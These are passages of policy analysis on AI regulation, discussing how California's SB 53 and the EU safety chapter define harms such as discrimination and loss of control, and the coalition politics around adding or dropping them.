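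SB 53 was a weaker test of the proposal because its definition left out discrimination. A civil rights group could still support the law in the hope that legislators would later extend its reporting and whistleblower rules to other harms. The groups that opposed a federal override of state AI laws had an easier task than either set of drafters, because they could agree that states should remain free to make rules without agreeing on which ones.

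The EU may get another chance to restore discrimination to the main list, because the chairs recommended regular reviews of the safety chapter, for example every two years, with input from outside experts and other interested groups. Restoring it would not require removing loss of control. If groups worried about catastrophe supported the change and companies opposed it, that would be evidence against the distraction hypothesis. But if those groups opposed it because they feared that companies would do less about loss of control, critics would have a clear example of concern about one risk displacing action on another.
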